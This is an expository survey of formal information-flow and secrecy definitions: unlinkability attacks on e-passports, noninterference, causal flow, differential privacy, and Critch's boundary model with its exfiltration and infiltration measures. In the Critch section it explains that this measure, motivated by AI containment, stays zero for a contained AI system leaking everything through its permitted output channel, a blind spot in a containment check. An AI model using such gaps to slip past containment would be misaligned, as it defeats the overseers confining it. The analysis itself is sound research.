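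Hirschi and colleagues argue that bisimilarity is too restrictive and may produce spurious attacks. Horne and Mauw reply that bisimilarity distinguishes systems only by what an attacker can observe, and that the following attack works in practice. Suppose Alice has just passed a checkpoint, and its reader still holds her keys. An attacker places a fake passport near that reader and a fake reader near a traveller further on, then relays messages between them. If there is no error, the attacker learns that the traveller is Alice.

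The practical demonstration strongly supports Horne and Mauw's position on passports, but it does not show that unlinkability always needs bisimilarity. The real attacker knows where the reader is and that the traveller is no longer next to it. Horne and Mauw acknowledge that their original attack needs the game partly because the model leaves out this information. If the observer's local state included it, a single run might reveal the link.

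Whether unlinkability holds also depends on which systems are compared. Horne's timeline of the dispute includes a 2018 attack, found with trace equivalence, that can confirm two passports are different but not that they are the same. The attacker sends the random number from one passport session to two readers and passes their answers to the two sessions. If both sessions end in errors, the passports must be different, since otherwise one session would have succeeded. This attack breaks a strict definition of unlinkability but not the minimal one.

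ICAO confirmed that the relay attack could show that somebody had recently passed through a passport check, but pointed out that it disclosed no personal data. It also said the latest standard included a more secure protocol, PACE. Horne and Mauw then showed that almost the same attack works on PACE. Hirschi and colleagues had already found a different attack on PACE, in which two readers with the same keys authenticate each other. Adding information about which party is the reader and which is the passport prevents that attack but not the relay attack.

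Proving unlinkability in the stricter sense remains difficult. *Provably Unlinkable Smart Card-based Payments* (2023) gives a manual proof for its card protocol because neither ProVerif nor two related tools could verify even a simplified version.

Horne and Mauw recommend that passport readers delete keys soon after use, which shortens the time available for an attack. Disguising the error message would not be enough, because an attacker can still see whether the passport goes on to send its data or whether the gate opens. Horne and Mauw prefer to give the passport a new key for every session. The real system would then behave exactly like the ideal one, but countries would have to agree to accept such passports at their borders.

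## When do causal flow and an observer's gain in knowledge differ?

Most of the definitions so far limit what an observer can find out, but noninterference was originally about whether the protected agent has any effect on what the observer sees. We can ask the same about any two variables using *interventions*, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Directed Information* (2026) describes an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl writes $do(X=x)$ for setting $X$ to $x$. There is *causal flow* from $X$ to $Y$ if setting $X$ to different values changes $Y$.

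Suppose the protected agent holds a bit $b$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the observer sees a signal $s$. Four small systems show that causal flow and a gain in knowledge can occur together or separately.

| System | How the signal arises | Does setting $b$ by hand change $s$? | Does seeing $s$ reveal $b$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | $s = b$ | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | $s = 0$ | No | No |
| Common cause | A coin toss $c$ sets both, so $b = c$ and $s = c$ | No | Yes |
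| Mask | $s = b \oplus k$, where $k$ is a hidden random key | Yes | No |

In the common-cause system, the observer knows the bit even though the bit does not influence the signal. This knowledge holds only in the system's own runs, which do not include interventions. If somebody changed the bit after the coin landed, the observer would still infer the old value.

In the mask system, flipping the bit while the key stays the same always flips the signal. But an observer who cannot see the key still gives each value of the bit a probability of one half.

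### McLean's flow model

McLean's objection to nondeducibility, that it measures shared information rather than flow, applies to the common-cause system as much as to the audit log. McLean's remedy is to bring in time, since a cause comes before its effect. Let $H_t$ and $L_t$ be the values of all the protected and all the public objects at time $t$. A first attempt requires that the public values not depend on the protected values one step earlier:

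$$p(L_t \mid H_{t-1}) = p(L_t).$$

This permits audit logs, because a log changes after the public file it records. But an observer can combine what it sees at different times. Suppose the system shows the observer a random key at one step and the protected bit masked with that key at the next. Each value by itself is a fair coin toss whatever the bit is, but the two together reveal it. McLean therefore conditions on the earlier public values as well:

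$$p(L_t \mid H_{t-1}, L_{t-1}) = p(L_t \mid L_{t-1}).$$

This version rejects some systems that McLean considers secure. One of them guards against crashes by writing to the protected audit log first. A user asks to store a value, the system writes it to the log, and only then does the system write it to the public file. The log now predicts the public file one step ahead, so the condition fails. McLean says that the log has no causal influence on the file, and concludes that a breach requires both a statistical and a causal dependency. (This depends on how the system keeps to the order. If it checks the log before writing to the file, then altering the log by hand would block the write, and Pearl's test would find a flow.)

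McLean's *Flow Model* uses whole histories instead. If $H_{<t}$ and $L_{<t}$ are all the values before time $t$, the condition is

$$p(L_t \mid H_{<t}, L_{<t}) = p(L_t \mid L_{<t}).$$

The user's request is part of the public history, so the log adds nothing to it and the system passes.

McLean does not show that this works in general, but assumes that the full histories of all the objects are enough to separate harmful correlations from harmless ones. A small change to the example suggests that they aren't. Suppose the stored value comes from a hidden coin toss instead of a user's request. The public history does not record the toss, so the log predicts the public file and the model rejects the system, although neither file affects the other. If the coin set both files at the same moment, the model would accept the system, even though the causal structure is the same.

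The mask system can also satisfy the Flow Model. McLean notes that encryption violates the original definition of noninterference but can satisfy the Flow Model if we treat encryption as adding random noise, which means leaving the key out of the protected history.

Time-series researchers call the same comparison *transfer entropy*. It measures how much the past of one series helps predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. The Flow Model in effect requires zero transfer entropy from the protected side to the public side. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives an example in which transfer entropy is zero although the influence is as strong as possible. In a simplified version, the protected bit flips at every step, and the observer's screen always shows the opposite of the bit's previous value. If the screen and the bit match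 at the start, they always match, so the observer always knows the bit. The screen takes each new value from the protected bit, but the observer could have predicted that value from the screen's previous one, so the system passes the Flow Model.

### Learning about people from other people's data

Large studies often let observers learn about people whose data had no causal effect on the results. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research had established before he was born that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that research and hears that he smokes can conclude that he has an elevated risk, even though none of the studies used his data.

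An insurer that knows Mr. S smokes, but not whether smoking is harmful, learns something about him from research on the effects of smoking. Under probabilistic secrecy, his risk does not stay secret, because the probability the insurer assigns to his illness changes. Bun and colleagues reply that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

Bun and colleagues were defending the US Census Bureau, which planned to protect the 2020 census with *differential privacy*. Critics had used the protected data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, and found the predictions as accurate as those from the older census data. According to Bun and colleagues, these predictions reflect a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population. The prediction for a person changes if they move house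 or change their name.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Suppose a randomized algorithm $A$ takes one data point from each of $n$ people. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every person $i$, all data points $d_1, \ldots, d_n$, every alternative $d'_i$ and every output $o$,

$$\Pr[A(d_1,\ldots,d_i,\ldots,d_n)=o] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(d_1,\ldots,d'_i,\ldots,d_n)=o].$$

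A common method is to count the people with some condition and add random noise with a typical size of $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, changing one person's answer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2018) argues that differential privacy limits causal effects, not inferences. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic condition. Changing Ada's data point directly leaves the rest of the database unchanged, but if we could change her genes, Byron's might change too, and then both data points would affect the result.

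| What we set by hand | Largest factor by which the probability of a result can change | With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's data point | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | 1.11 |
| Ada's genes, which affect two data points | $e^{2\varepsilon}$ | 1.22 |
| Something that affects 100 data points | $e^{100\varepsilon}$ | about 22,000 |

A reader of the result can use all these connections. In an extreme case, either all 1,000 participants have the condition or none does. The noise is usually around 10, so a published count near 1,000 reveals everyone's status, even though each answer changed the count by at most 1.

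Some researchers concluded from such cases that differential privacy secretly assumes that people's data are independent, or that the attacker already knows everyone else's data. Either assumption would turn the limit on effects into a limit on what an attacker can infer about one data point. Tschantz and colleagues reply that the guarantee needs neither assumption if we read it causally, because setting one data point by hand breaks its association with the others:

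$$\Pr[O=o \mid do(D_i=d_i)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O=o \mid do(D_i=d'_i)].$$

The same limit can fail if we replace the interventions with ordinary conditioning, because learning that Ada has the condition also makes it more likely that Byron has it.

We can also state the guarantee in terms of what an attacker believes after seeing the output. *SoK*, a later version by Tschantz, Sen and Datta, describes Kasiviswanathan and Smith's result that the attacker's beliefs about Ada at that point depend very little on which data point she supplied. Those beliefs may still be quite different from the ones the attacker held before the survey.

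This comparison helps Ada decide whether to take part, since people could conclude almost as much about her if she stayed out. It is less useful to the participants as a group. If the result would let insurers identify families at risk, the families may want to stop the survey, and to decide that they need to know what the result would reveal. The 2020 version connects this to Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets *from* you, which are data you supply, and secrets *about* you, which other people's data may reveal.

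### When the attacker's ignorance does the work

Differential privacy requires an algorithm to supply its own randomness. Some researchers have tried to add less noise, or none, by relying on what the attacker doesn't know about the data. Damien Desfontaines shows in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* that, under this approach, a causal definition does not solve all the problems with related data.

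The causal definition draws a database from the population, changes one record and compares the outputs. Adam Smith suggested a counterexample in which the population produces every record three times. The algorithm looks for a value that appears only once alongside a value that appears twice, changes the single value to match the pair, and then publishes the whole database. Changing any one record does not affect the output, because the algorithm restores it from the two remaining copies, so the algorithm passes the test perfectly even though it publishes every record.

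This algorithm fails ordinary differential privacy, which compares all possible databases, including those without copies. The counterexample affects only definitions restricted to databases the population could actually produce. It also shows that, in general, testing causes one at a time can miss their joint effect. Setting any one record alone does not change the output, but setting all three copies together would.

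A second problem with partial knowledge is that some definitions treat a better-informed attacker as weaker. Suppose a hidden parameter is either +1 or −1 and every record lies close to it. An attacker who doesn't know the parameter can infer it from the average of the records, and so learns the approximate value of every record. An attacker who already knows the parameter learns almost nothing from the average, so an algorithm that releases the average looks safer against the attacker who knows more.

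Desfontaines proposes using such definitions only when we can separate the secret from what the attacker knows. This requires describing the data as the result of independent random choices, where one determines the secret and others determine the attacker's knowledge. Under this condition, the causal definition agrees with the one based on conditioning, and more knowledge always makes an attacker stronger.

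The condition can force the analyst to redefine the secret. Suppose people vote in pairs, and partners tend to vote alike. If the attacker may know how one partner voted, the other partner's vote cannot be the secret, because it is not independent of what the attacker knows. The analyst must either define the secret as whether the two voted the same way, or assume that the attacker knows neither vote and protect the pair together.

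### Noninterference as the absence of an effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that noninterference is exactly the absence of a causal effect. Their machine receives protected and public inputs at each step and may make random choices. It satisfies probabilistic noninterference if each sequence of public outputs is equally likely under any two input sequences with the same public inputs.

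To connect this with Pearl's theory, they introduce a variable for each input and each public output at each time, and an equation that gives each public output in terms of the inputs so far. The protected inputs have an *effect* on the public outputs if, with the public inputs fixed, setting the protected inputs to two different sequences gives the outputs different probabilities. They prove that the machine has interference exactly when such an effect exists for some sequence of public inputs.

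The main idea is to translate the machine into equations. Setting the input variables by hand replaces their equations with constants, and the remaining equations calculate what the machine would do with those inputs. If two protected input sequences lead to different public outputs, that difference counts as interference in the machine and as a causal effect in the equations.

The theorem's test compares probabilities. By this test, the bit in the mask system has no effect on the signal, which is 0 half the time whatever the bit is. An effect appears only if we treat the key as another input and hold it fixed. The test also shows no effect in the exclusive-or channel, because inputs set in advance cannot depend on what the protected agent has just seen.

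If we choose the protected inputs independently of everything else, the observer gains evidence about them, in Halpern and O'Neill's sense, exactly when they affect what the observer sees. So the causal test and the knowledge-based test disagree only when something else already connects the secret to what the observer sees, as the coin does in the common-cause system.

Tschantz and colleagues wanted to find out how websites use information about their visitors, without access to the websites' code. They proved that no outside test can establish interference or noninterference with certainty, since a system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same outputs by coincidence. But interference is a causal effect, so an analyst can test for it the way a medical researcher tests a drug. The analyst assigns different user profiles at random and checks whether the advertisements differ by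 more than chance would explain.

Earlier work by Guha and colleagues found that a profile suggesting a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools. A visitor would have no reason to connect sexual orientation with nursing schools, and so would not realize that clicking on such an advertisement might reveal his orientation to the school.

An experiment like this tests the whole system, including the advertisers. If Google passes a visitor's data to an advertiser, who then buys different advertisements, the experiment shows an effect even if Google's program would satisfy noninterference on its own.

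### Measuring causal flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, measure causal flow in bits. They start from the formula for mutual information and replace observations with interventions:

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

They also define the flow from $X$ to $Y$ while *imposing* a third variable, which means also setting that variable by hand and averaging over its values. According to *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), the flow for each imposed value is the mutual information we would find in an experiment that randomized $X$.

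| System | Mutual information between $b$ and $s$ | Causal flow from $b$ to $s$ | Causal flow, imposing the coin or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | |
| Common cause | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

One of Ay and Polani's examples combines the last two cases. A random bit $W$ determines two copies, $X$ and $Y$, and a fourth variable $Z$ is $X \oplus Y$. Since the copies always agree, $Z$ is always 0. $X$ and $Y$ share 1 bit of mutual information, but there is no flow between them. $W$ and $Z$ share no information, even if we know $Y$, but 1 bit flows from $W$ to $Z$ when we impose $Y$, because $Z$ copies $W$ if we hold $Y$ at 0, for example.

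Whether this last bit matters depends on who can intervene. In the system as built, $W$ always cancels out, so nobody can use it to send anything to $Z$. An attacker able to tamper with $Y$, however, could read $W$ from $Z$.

Another example shows that we cannot work out the flow just by watching a system. Again $X$ and $Y$ are always equal. In one version, $Z$ copies $X$. In the other, $Z$ copies $X$ if $X$ and $Y$ are equal and is random if they differ. Since they never differ, the two versions produce the same data, and an observer learns the same amount about $X$ from $Z$ in both. But the flow from $X$ to $Z$ while imposing $Y$ is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

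When agents interact repeatedly, the observer also influences the protected agent, and mutual information counts both directions. *Directed Information* separates them. If $H^n$ is the protected agent's history over $n$ steps and $L^n$ the observer's, then

$$I(H^n; L^n) = I(H^n \to L^n) + I(L^{n-1} \to H^n).$$

The arrows stand for directed information, which adds up how much one agent's history helps to predict each new value of the other. If an audit log records 1,000 random bits that the observer typed, the two histories share 1,000 bits, all in the second term. Separating the terms this way resolves McLean's complaint about audit logs, but a hidden coin can still produce directed information between agents that do not affect each other.

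Researchers disagree on the best measure of causal flow. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that Ay and Polani's measure, transfer entropy and directed information all violate natural requirements in systems with no more than three variables. Ay later proposed an alternative that needs no interventions. It groups the values of a variable that have the same effect in a mechanism, and measures only the information about which group the value is in. Suppose $Z$ copies $Y$, and $X$ always happens to equal $Y$. The mechanism for $Z$ does not depend on $X$, so all values of $X$ fall into one group and the flow from $X$ is zero.

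### What an agent can learn from those who affect it

If information travels only along causal lines, an agent should be able to learn about others only from those who can affect it. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, van der Meyden (2008) tests this idea. Suppose a policy states which agents may affect which, and let $I_u$ be the set of other agents that may directly affect agent $u$. Whatever $u$ knows about other agents should then be distributed knowledge among the members of $I_u$:

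$$K_u\varphi \Rightarrow D_{I_u}\varphi.$$

The principle fails for a widely used version of noninterference that Haigh and Young proposed in 1987. For example, a system might contain two government departments, each with its own press officer, and a journalist. Each department may affect only its own press officer, and both officers may affect the journalist. Haigh and Young's definition removes every action that could not have reached the journalist through a chain of permitted steps, and lets the journalist see anything that depends only on the sequence that remains.

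Suppose the first department acts, then the second, and then both officers issue statements. The definition keeps all four actions in their original order, so it allows the journalist to see which department acted first. But each officer knows about only one department, and the two could not work out the order even by pooling their knowledge. The journalist has therefore learned something that the permitted sources could not have supplied.

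Van der Meyden's repair is to define the most that each agent may know. Whenever an agent acts, everyone it may affect receives the fact that it acted, together with everything the agent was itself permitted to know. If agent $v$ performs action $a$ after a sequence $\alpha$, then

$$ta_u(\alpha a) = \begin{cases} (ta_u(\alpha),\, ta_v(\alpha),\, a) & \text{if } v \text{ may affect } u,\\ ta_u(\alpha) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

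A system is *TA-secure* if what each agent $u$ sees depends only on $ta_u$. In the example, each officer sends the journalist news of one department, and the combined news is the same whichever department acted first. A stricter version, *TO-security*, lets agents pass on only what they have observed, so a press officer cannot forward an attachment without reading it.

The principle also needs correcting. Suppose two people each press a button and a third person, who may see both, notices who pressed first. The policy allows this, even though the first two could not work out the order by pooling what they know. Van der Meyden therefore adds the order of the group's own actions to its pooled knowledge. The policy must also have no loops. If the journalist could influence the officers, the journalist could combine knowledge of that influence with the officers' reports and learn more than the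 officers know.

With these changes, TA-security and TO-security each imply a suitable version of the principle. The converse fails because a system can satisfy the principle but still let an agent learn whether its own action came before or after another agent's. The principle does not cover this fact because it is partly about the agent itself. Van der Meyden extends the principle to such facts, and the extended version holds exactly when the system is secure, so the same systems are secure under the causal and knowledge-based definitions.

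The equivalence covers only deterministic systems that start in a known state, so only agents' actions can vary, and a random key must be modeled as an action. Suppose one agent chooses a bit, another chooses the key, and only the second is allowed to affect the observer. The observer sees the bit masked with the key and so learns whether the two differ. The agent who chose the key does not know this, so the observer's knowledge violates the principle even though the bit remains secret.

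The observer in the mask system therefore does learn something, but it is about the bit and the key together. Halpern and O'Neill's definitions do not count this knowledge because it is not a local fact about the protected agent. Much of the difference between causal flow and knowledge in this case comes from which facts we choose to protect.

Van der Meyden leaves open how to extend the results to systems with loops, simultaneous actions or random effects.

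### Flow whose meaning depends on context

Benthall (2018), in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, argues that the phrase "information flow" is ambiguous because "information" can mean either a message or what someone can learn from it. Suppose a teacher privately tells each student their rank in a test. Eve learns that she came first, and Bob learns that he came second. Eve can infer that Bob was told he came second or lower. Neither message influenced the other, so it is unclear whether information about Bob has flowed to Eve.

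Benthall keeps both meanings and connects them by defining a *situated information flow* as a causal flow that has regular associations with other events because of its place in a larger causal structure. Eve's message flowed to her from the test results. She learns about Bob from it because the same results determined his message and she knows how ranking works.

On this account, the signal in the common-cause system flows from the coin, and the observer can learn the value of the bit from it. In the mask system, the bit affects the signal, but the observer can learn nothing about the bit from the signal without the key. If the observer obtains the key a year later, they can recover the bit from the stored signal, although nothing more has flowed from the bit.

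Privacy laws use both meanings too. The US health privacy rules define psychotherapy notes mainly by their origin, as notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps separate from the medical record. The US law on financial privacy covers information that customers supply or that results from a transaction. It also covers personal financial information that an institution has "otherwise obtained", a category that depends on what the information is about, wherever it came from.

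In *Situated Information Flow Theory*, Benthall argues that restrictions on transfers of data are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow. An institution can record where each item came from and keep the restricted ones apart. But to withhold everything that reveals a person's income, it would have to know what the recipient already knows, since a postcode may reveal it to someone who has the right statistics.

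## Should leakage from an agent be defined by an observer's knowledge or by flow between variables?

When a processor's power consumption reveals a cryptographic key or a person's face reveals a thought, it is natural to say that information has escaped from inside an agent. This description requires a line between the agent's inside and outside. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, draws one in a model of living systems intended for AI safety. One motivation for the model is the problem of containment, which is how to confine an AI system so that it interacts with the outside world only through specific output channels.

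The model divides the state of the whole world at time $t$ into four parts:

- $V_t$, the agent's interior, which Critch calls its viscera;
- $A_t$, the parts of its boundary that the interior mainly controls, which we can read as its actions;
- $P_t$, the parts of its boundary that the environment mainly controls, which we can read as its perceptions;
- $E_t$, the environment.

Together the four parts describe everything in the world, and the next state depends only on the present one. If the boundary is perfect, the interior affects the environment only through the actions, and the environment affects the interior only through the perceptions. Critch measures departures from this with conditional mutual information:

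$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big),$$

$$\text{Infil}(\phi) = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a probability distribution over histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for different times, such as by taking their average or maximum. *Exfiltration* is zero if someone who knows the present actions, perceptions and environment could not predict the next perceptions and environment any better by also knowing the interior. *Infiltration* is the same idea in the other direction.

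The measured exfiltration depends heavily on the choice of Agg. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps, releasing a 128-bit key in one step and nothing in the others. Its average exfiltration is about 0.0001 bits per step, and its maximum is 128 bits. If it releases the key one bit at a time instead, the average stays the same but the maximum falls to 1 bit. A sum would give 128 bits in both cases.

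*Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) proposes accepting boundaries that leak up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, because all physical boundaries leak. This proposal has the same problem. At 0.01 bits per step, the whole key could leak in 12,800 steps.

### Five small systems

We can compare exfiltration with secrecy by treating the interior as the protected agent and the environment as the observer. In the following systems, $s$, $k$ and $e$ are independent fair coin tosses, the actions and perceptions never change unless stated otherwise, and Agg is the maximum.

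- **Announcement.** The interior holds $s$. The agent sets its action to $s$, and the environment records the action.
- **Side leak.** The interior holds $s$, and the environment picks it up directly.
- **Shared bit.** The interior and the environment both hold $s$ from the start and keep it.
- **Masked bit.** The interior holds $s$ and a key $k$, and the environment picks up $s \oplus k$ directly.
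- **Mixed bit.** The interior holds $s$ and the environment holds $e$. At the next step, $s \oplus e$ replaces $e$ in the environment.

| System | Exfiltration | What the observer knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0 | $s$ |
| Side leak | 1 bit | $s$ |
| Shared bit | 0 | $s$ |
| Masked bit | 1 bit | Whether $s$ and $k$ differ, but not $s$ |
| Mixed bit | 1 bit | $s$, but only if it remembers $e$ |

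The announcement has no exfiltration because the formula conditions on the action, which already equals $s$ when the environment records it. The shared bit has no exfiltration because the formula conditions on the environment, which contains $s$ from the start. The two columns clearly agree only for the side leak.

Even so, exfiltration also describes what one particular observer learns at each step. The conditional mutual information is the average amount that an observer who already knows $A_t$, $P_t$ and $E_t$ learns about $V_t$ from the next perceptions and environment. It is zero exactly when nothing this observer might see next would change its probabilities for $V_t$. Most of the disagreements in the table come from the choice of observer, secret and starting point.

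### Which disagreements can be repaired

The two definitions agree about the masked bit once we specify what is secret. As with the encrypted bit earlier, total secrecy of the whole interior fails, but f-secrecy holds if only $s$ is secret. Exfiltration matches both results, since it is 1 bit for the whole interior and falls to zero if we replace $V_t$ with $s$ in the formula.

But this change to the formula can hide a leak. If the agent later announces $k$, the observer combines it with the masked bit and learns $s$. Exfiltration of $s$ is still zero at every step, because the masked bit reveals nothing about $s$ by itself, and the formula already conditions on both $k$ and $s \oplus k$ when the environment records $k$. A test of what the observer knows at the end detects this leak.

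For the mixed bit, we need to specify what the observer remembers. In Critch's model, the environment is everything outside the agent, so once $s \oplus e$ has replaced $e$, no record of $e$ exists outside and nobody there can work out $s$. The formula still conditions on $e$, as if a record remained. If we add a copy of $e$ to the environment, the observer does learn $s$, and the two definitions agree. We could instead stop conditioning on the earlier environment, which would reduce the mixed bit's exfiltration to zero, but then the shared bit would count as a leak of 1 bit.

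The definitions agree about the shared bit if we ask what the observer *learns* rather than what it knows, since it learns nothing new. Whether we should ask that depends on how the bit came to be shared. Histories in the model begin at the earliest time of interest, so an analyst who starts the record just after a side leak will find a shared bit and no exfiltration. Someone may also know a program's internal state by running an exact copy, although nothing has left the original.

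The disagreement about the announcement concerns policy, and specifying the secret or the observer does not remove it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), which explains the model for a wider audience, describes exfiltration as mind-reading and contrasts it with influencing the world on purpose through words and actions. A definition based only on the observer's knowledge misses this difference. But agents also give away secrets through their actions by mistake, like the website customer whose discount code gave away her card number. Exfiltration is zero in her case, and also for a contained AI system that sends everything it knows through its permitted output channel.

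What counts as an action is also unclear. The definition covers whatever the interior mainly controls, whether or not the agent chooses it. A blush would therefore be an action, and a processor's power consumption might be one too. A key that leaks through power consumption would then add nothing to exfiltration. A commenter on Critch's post doubts that actions and perceptions are natural categories, since both sides or neither may seem to control some parts of a boundary. Critch suggests dividing the parts with the Shapley value, a standard way to share credit among several contributors. This would settle most unclear cases, but a blush would still be an action.

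### Conditioning does more than subtract

Exfiltration is a form of transfer entropy that also conditions on the boundary. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue that transfer entropy does not measure flow. For them, information flows from one process to another only if it can be attributed solely to the first. Their main example is the mixed bit, with a new random $s$ at each step.

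Knowing the interior alone doesn't help us predict the environment's next state, because $e$ could be either value. Once we know $e$, the interior determines the next state, so transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to the interior. But if we instead start by knowing the interior's value $s$, the environment's own past determines the next state, and the same reasoning assigns the bit to the environment. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two together and belongs to neither.

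They trace the mistake to the idea that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence. Researchers who use the *partial information decomposition* divide what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. Each source has some *unique* information, the *redundant* information is available from either source, and the *synergistic* information is available only from both together. If $U$ is the interior's unique information, $R$ the redundant information and $S$ the synergistic information, then

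$$I(V_t;E_{t+1}) = U + R, \qquad I(V_t;E_{t+1}\mid E_t) = U + S.$$

Conditioning on the earlier environment removes $R$ but adds $S$. For the mixed bit, $S$ is 1 bit and the other parts are zero.

Transfer entropy can also miss influence. If two independent random series determine a third by exclusive or, the transfer entropy from each of them to the third is zero. Exfiltration is 1 bit if one source is the interior and the other two series belong to the environment, because the formula then conditions on the other source. Again, the bit belongs to neither source alone.

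James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, propose an alternative borrowed from cryptography. Imagine that Alice sees the interior at time $t$, Bob sees the environment at time $t+1$, and Eve sees the environment at time $t$. Alice and Bob may talk in public. The flow from the interior to the environment is *intrinsic* to the extent that they can agree on a key that stays secret from Eve. Since this is hard to calculate, the paper uses an upper bound:

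$$I(V_t;E_{t+1}\downarrow E_t) = \min_{p(\bar e \mid e)} I(V_t;E_{t+1}\mid \bar E_t),$$

where $\bar E_t$ is any garbled version of what Eve sees. *Shared* flow is the amount by which ordinary mutual information exceeds this value, and *synergistic* flow is the amount by which conditional mutual information exceeds it.

| System | Intrinsic flow | Shared flow | Synergistic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
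| Side leak | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mixed bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Mixed bit, with $e$ in a notebook | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed-bit system, completely garbling Eve's information leaves Alice and Bob with two unrelated bits, so the minimum is zero. With the notebook, Bob can also see $e$ and work out $s$, whatever happens to Eve's copy.

In all four cases, intrinsic flow equals what the environment actually learns about the interior. That makes it a better measure of leakage than exfiltration if the model includes every record that anyone keeps. If the model might be missing a record, exfiltration is safer, because it is calculated as if someone remembers the earlier environment. James and colleagues define flow by what an eavesdropper cannot know, so their repair of the flow-based approach depends on a notion of secrecy.

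Researchers still disagree about how to measure unique information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) finds inconsistencies in the usual decomposition and proposes separate measures of unique and synergistic information for three or more sources.

### Is exfiltration causal?

Critch introduces the boundary with a causal diagram in Pearl's style, but the formulas use ordinary probabilities. According to *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025), transfer entropy belongs to a tradition based on prediction rather than on inferring causes from experiments. Users of LessWrong, the forum where Critch's post appeared, have disputed whether prediction is enough to define a boundary.

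The four parts of the model describe the whole world, so no outside factor, such as a coin flip, can affect both the interior and the environment. If knowing the interior still improves a prediction when everything else is known, the interior must affect the outcome. With a less complete description, an omitted common cause could produce exfiltration without any influence from the interior.

But influence can also exist without exfiltration. In one version of the shared bit, the environment keeps its own copy of $s$. In another, it copies the interior's bit again at every step. Both versions produce the same histories, with zero exfiltration, and the observer knows $s$ in both. But if somebody changed the interior's bit, only the second environment's copy would change. An online backup that mirrors a password file is like the second environment. After the first copy, it receives no new information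 until the user changes the password.

To detect this link, the analyst must choose a distribution $\phi$ that includes histories in which the password changes. Some critics on the forum consider this choice too subjective and would start from a causal model of the world's mechanisms. They cite work such as *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, which defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. We can test whether a system fits this definition only by considering interventions.

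Interventions alone may not solve the problem of joint influence, since James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's interventional measure has the same flaw as transfer entropy. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) addresses both problems by setting the sources independently at random and then separating unique from synergistic contributions. The interior's unique contribution is 1 bit in the copying version of the shared bit and zero in the keeping version. For the mixed bit, the whole contribution is synergistic.

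A related dispute is whether a *Markov blanket* can mark the boundary of an agent that moves. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that such a blanket cannot mark an agent's boundary in a physical model of the world. If an agent goes left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of places encloses the agent and nothing else.

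John Wentworth replied that the variables need not be places. They could be quantities such as the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski later qualified the original claim, but pointed out that these quantities may have no position in the underlying causal graph, so it is hard to say which are inputs and which are outputs. Knowledge-based definitions avoid this difficulty because an agent's local state can be any function of the state of the world.

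### What can be known beyond a boundary

Knowledge-based definitions can also use boundaries. Guttman and Rowe (2015), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, study systems of separate locations that send messages through one-way channels. An observer watches some channels and tries to deduce what happened on others, called the source. There is *no disclosure* if everything that could happen at the source is compatible with everything the observer might see, which is nondeducibility again. A *cut* is a set of channels that every path between the source and the observer must cross.

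According to the *cut principle*, a source that discloses nothing to the cut discloses nothing to the observer. The proof starts with any observation and any behaviour of the source. The observation occurs in some execution, with certain events at the cut. Because the source discloses nothing to the cut, another execution combines those same events with the chosen behaviour. The two sides are connected only through the cut, so we can join the source's side of the second execution to the observer's side of the first. The result is an execution with both the chosen behaviour and the original observation.

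The paths in this definition ignore channel direction. A supplier who sends the same code to two customers gives each knowledge about the other, although the customers exchange no messages. A boundary that limits knowledge therefore has to include an agent's perceptions as well as its actions.

This also changes how we must model the shared bit. Guttman and Rowe prove that two locations disclose nothing about each other if no path connects them. The interior and the environment can therefore share a bit only if the model includes whatever gave it to them, which is history that exfiltration leaves out. If that connection bypasses the agent's actions and perceptions, these no longer form a cut between the interior and the environment.

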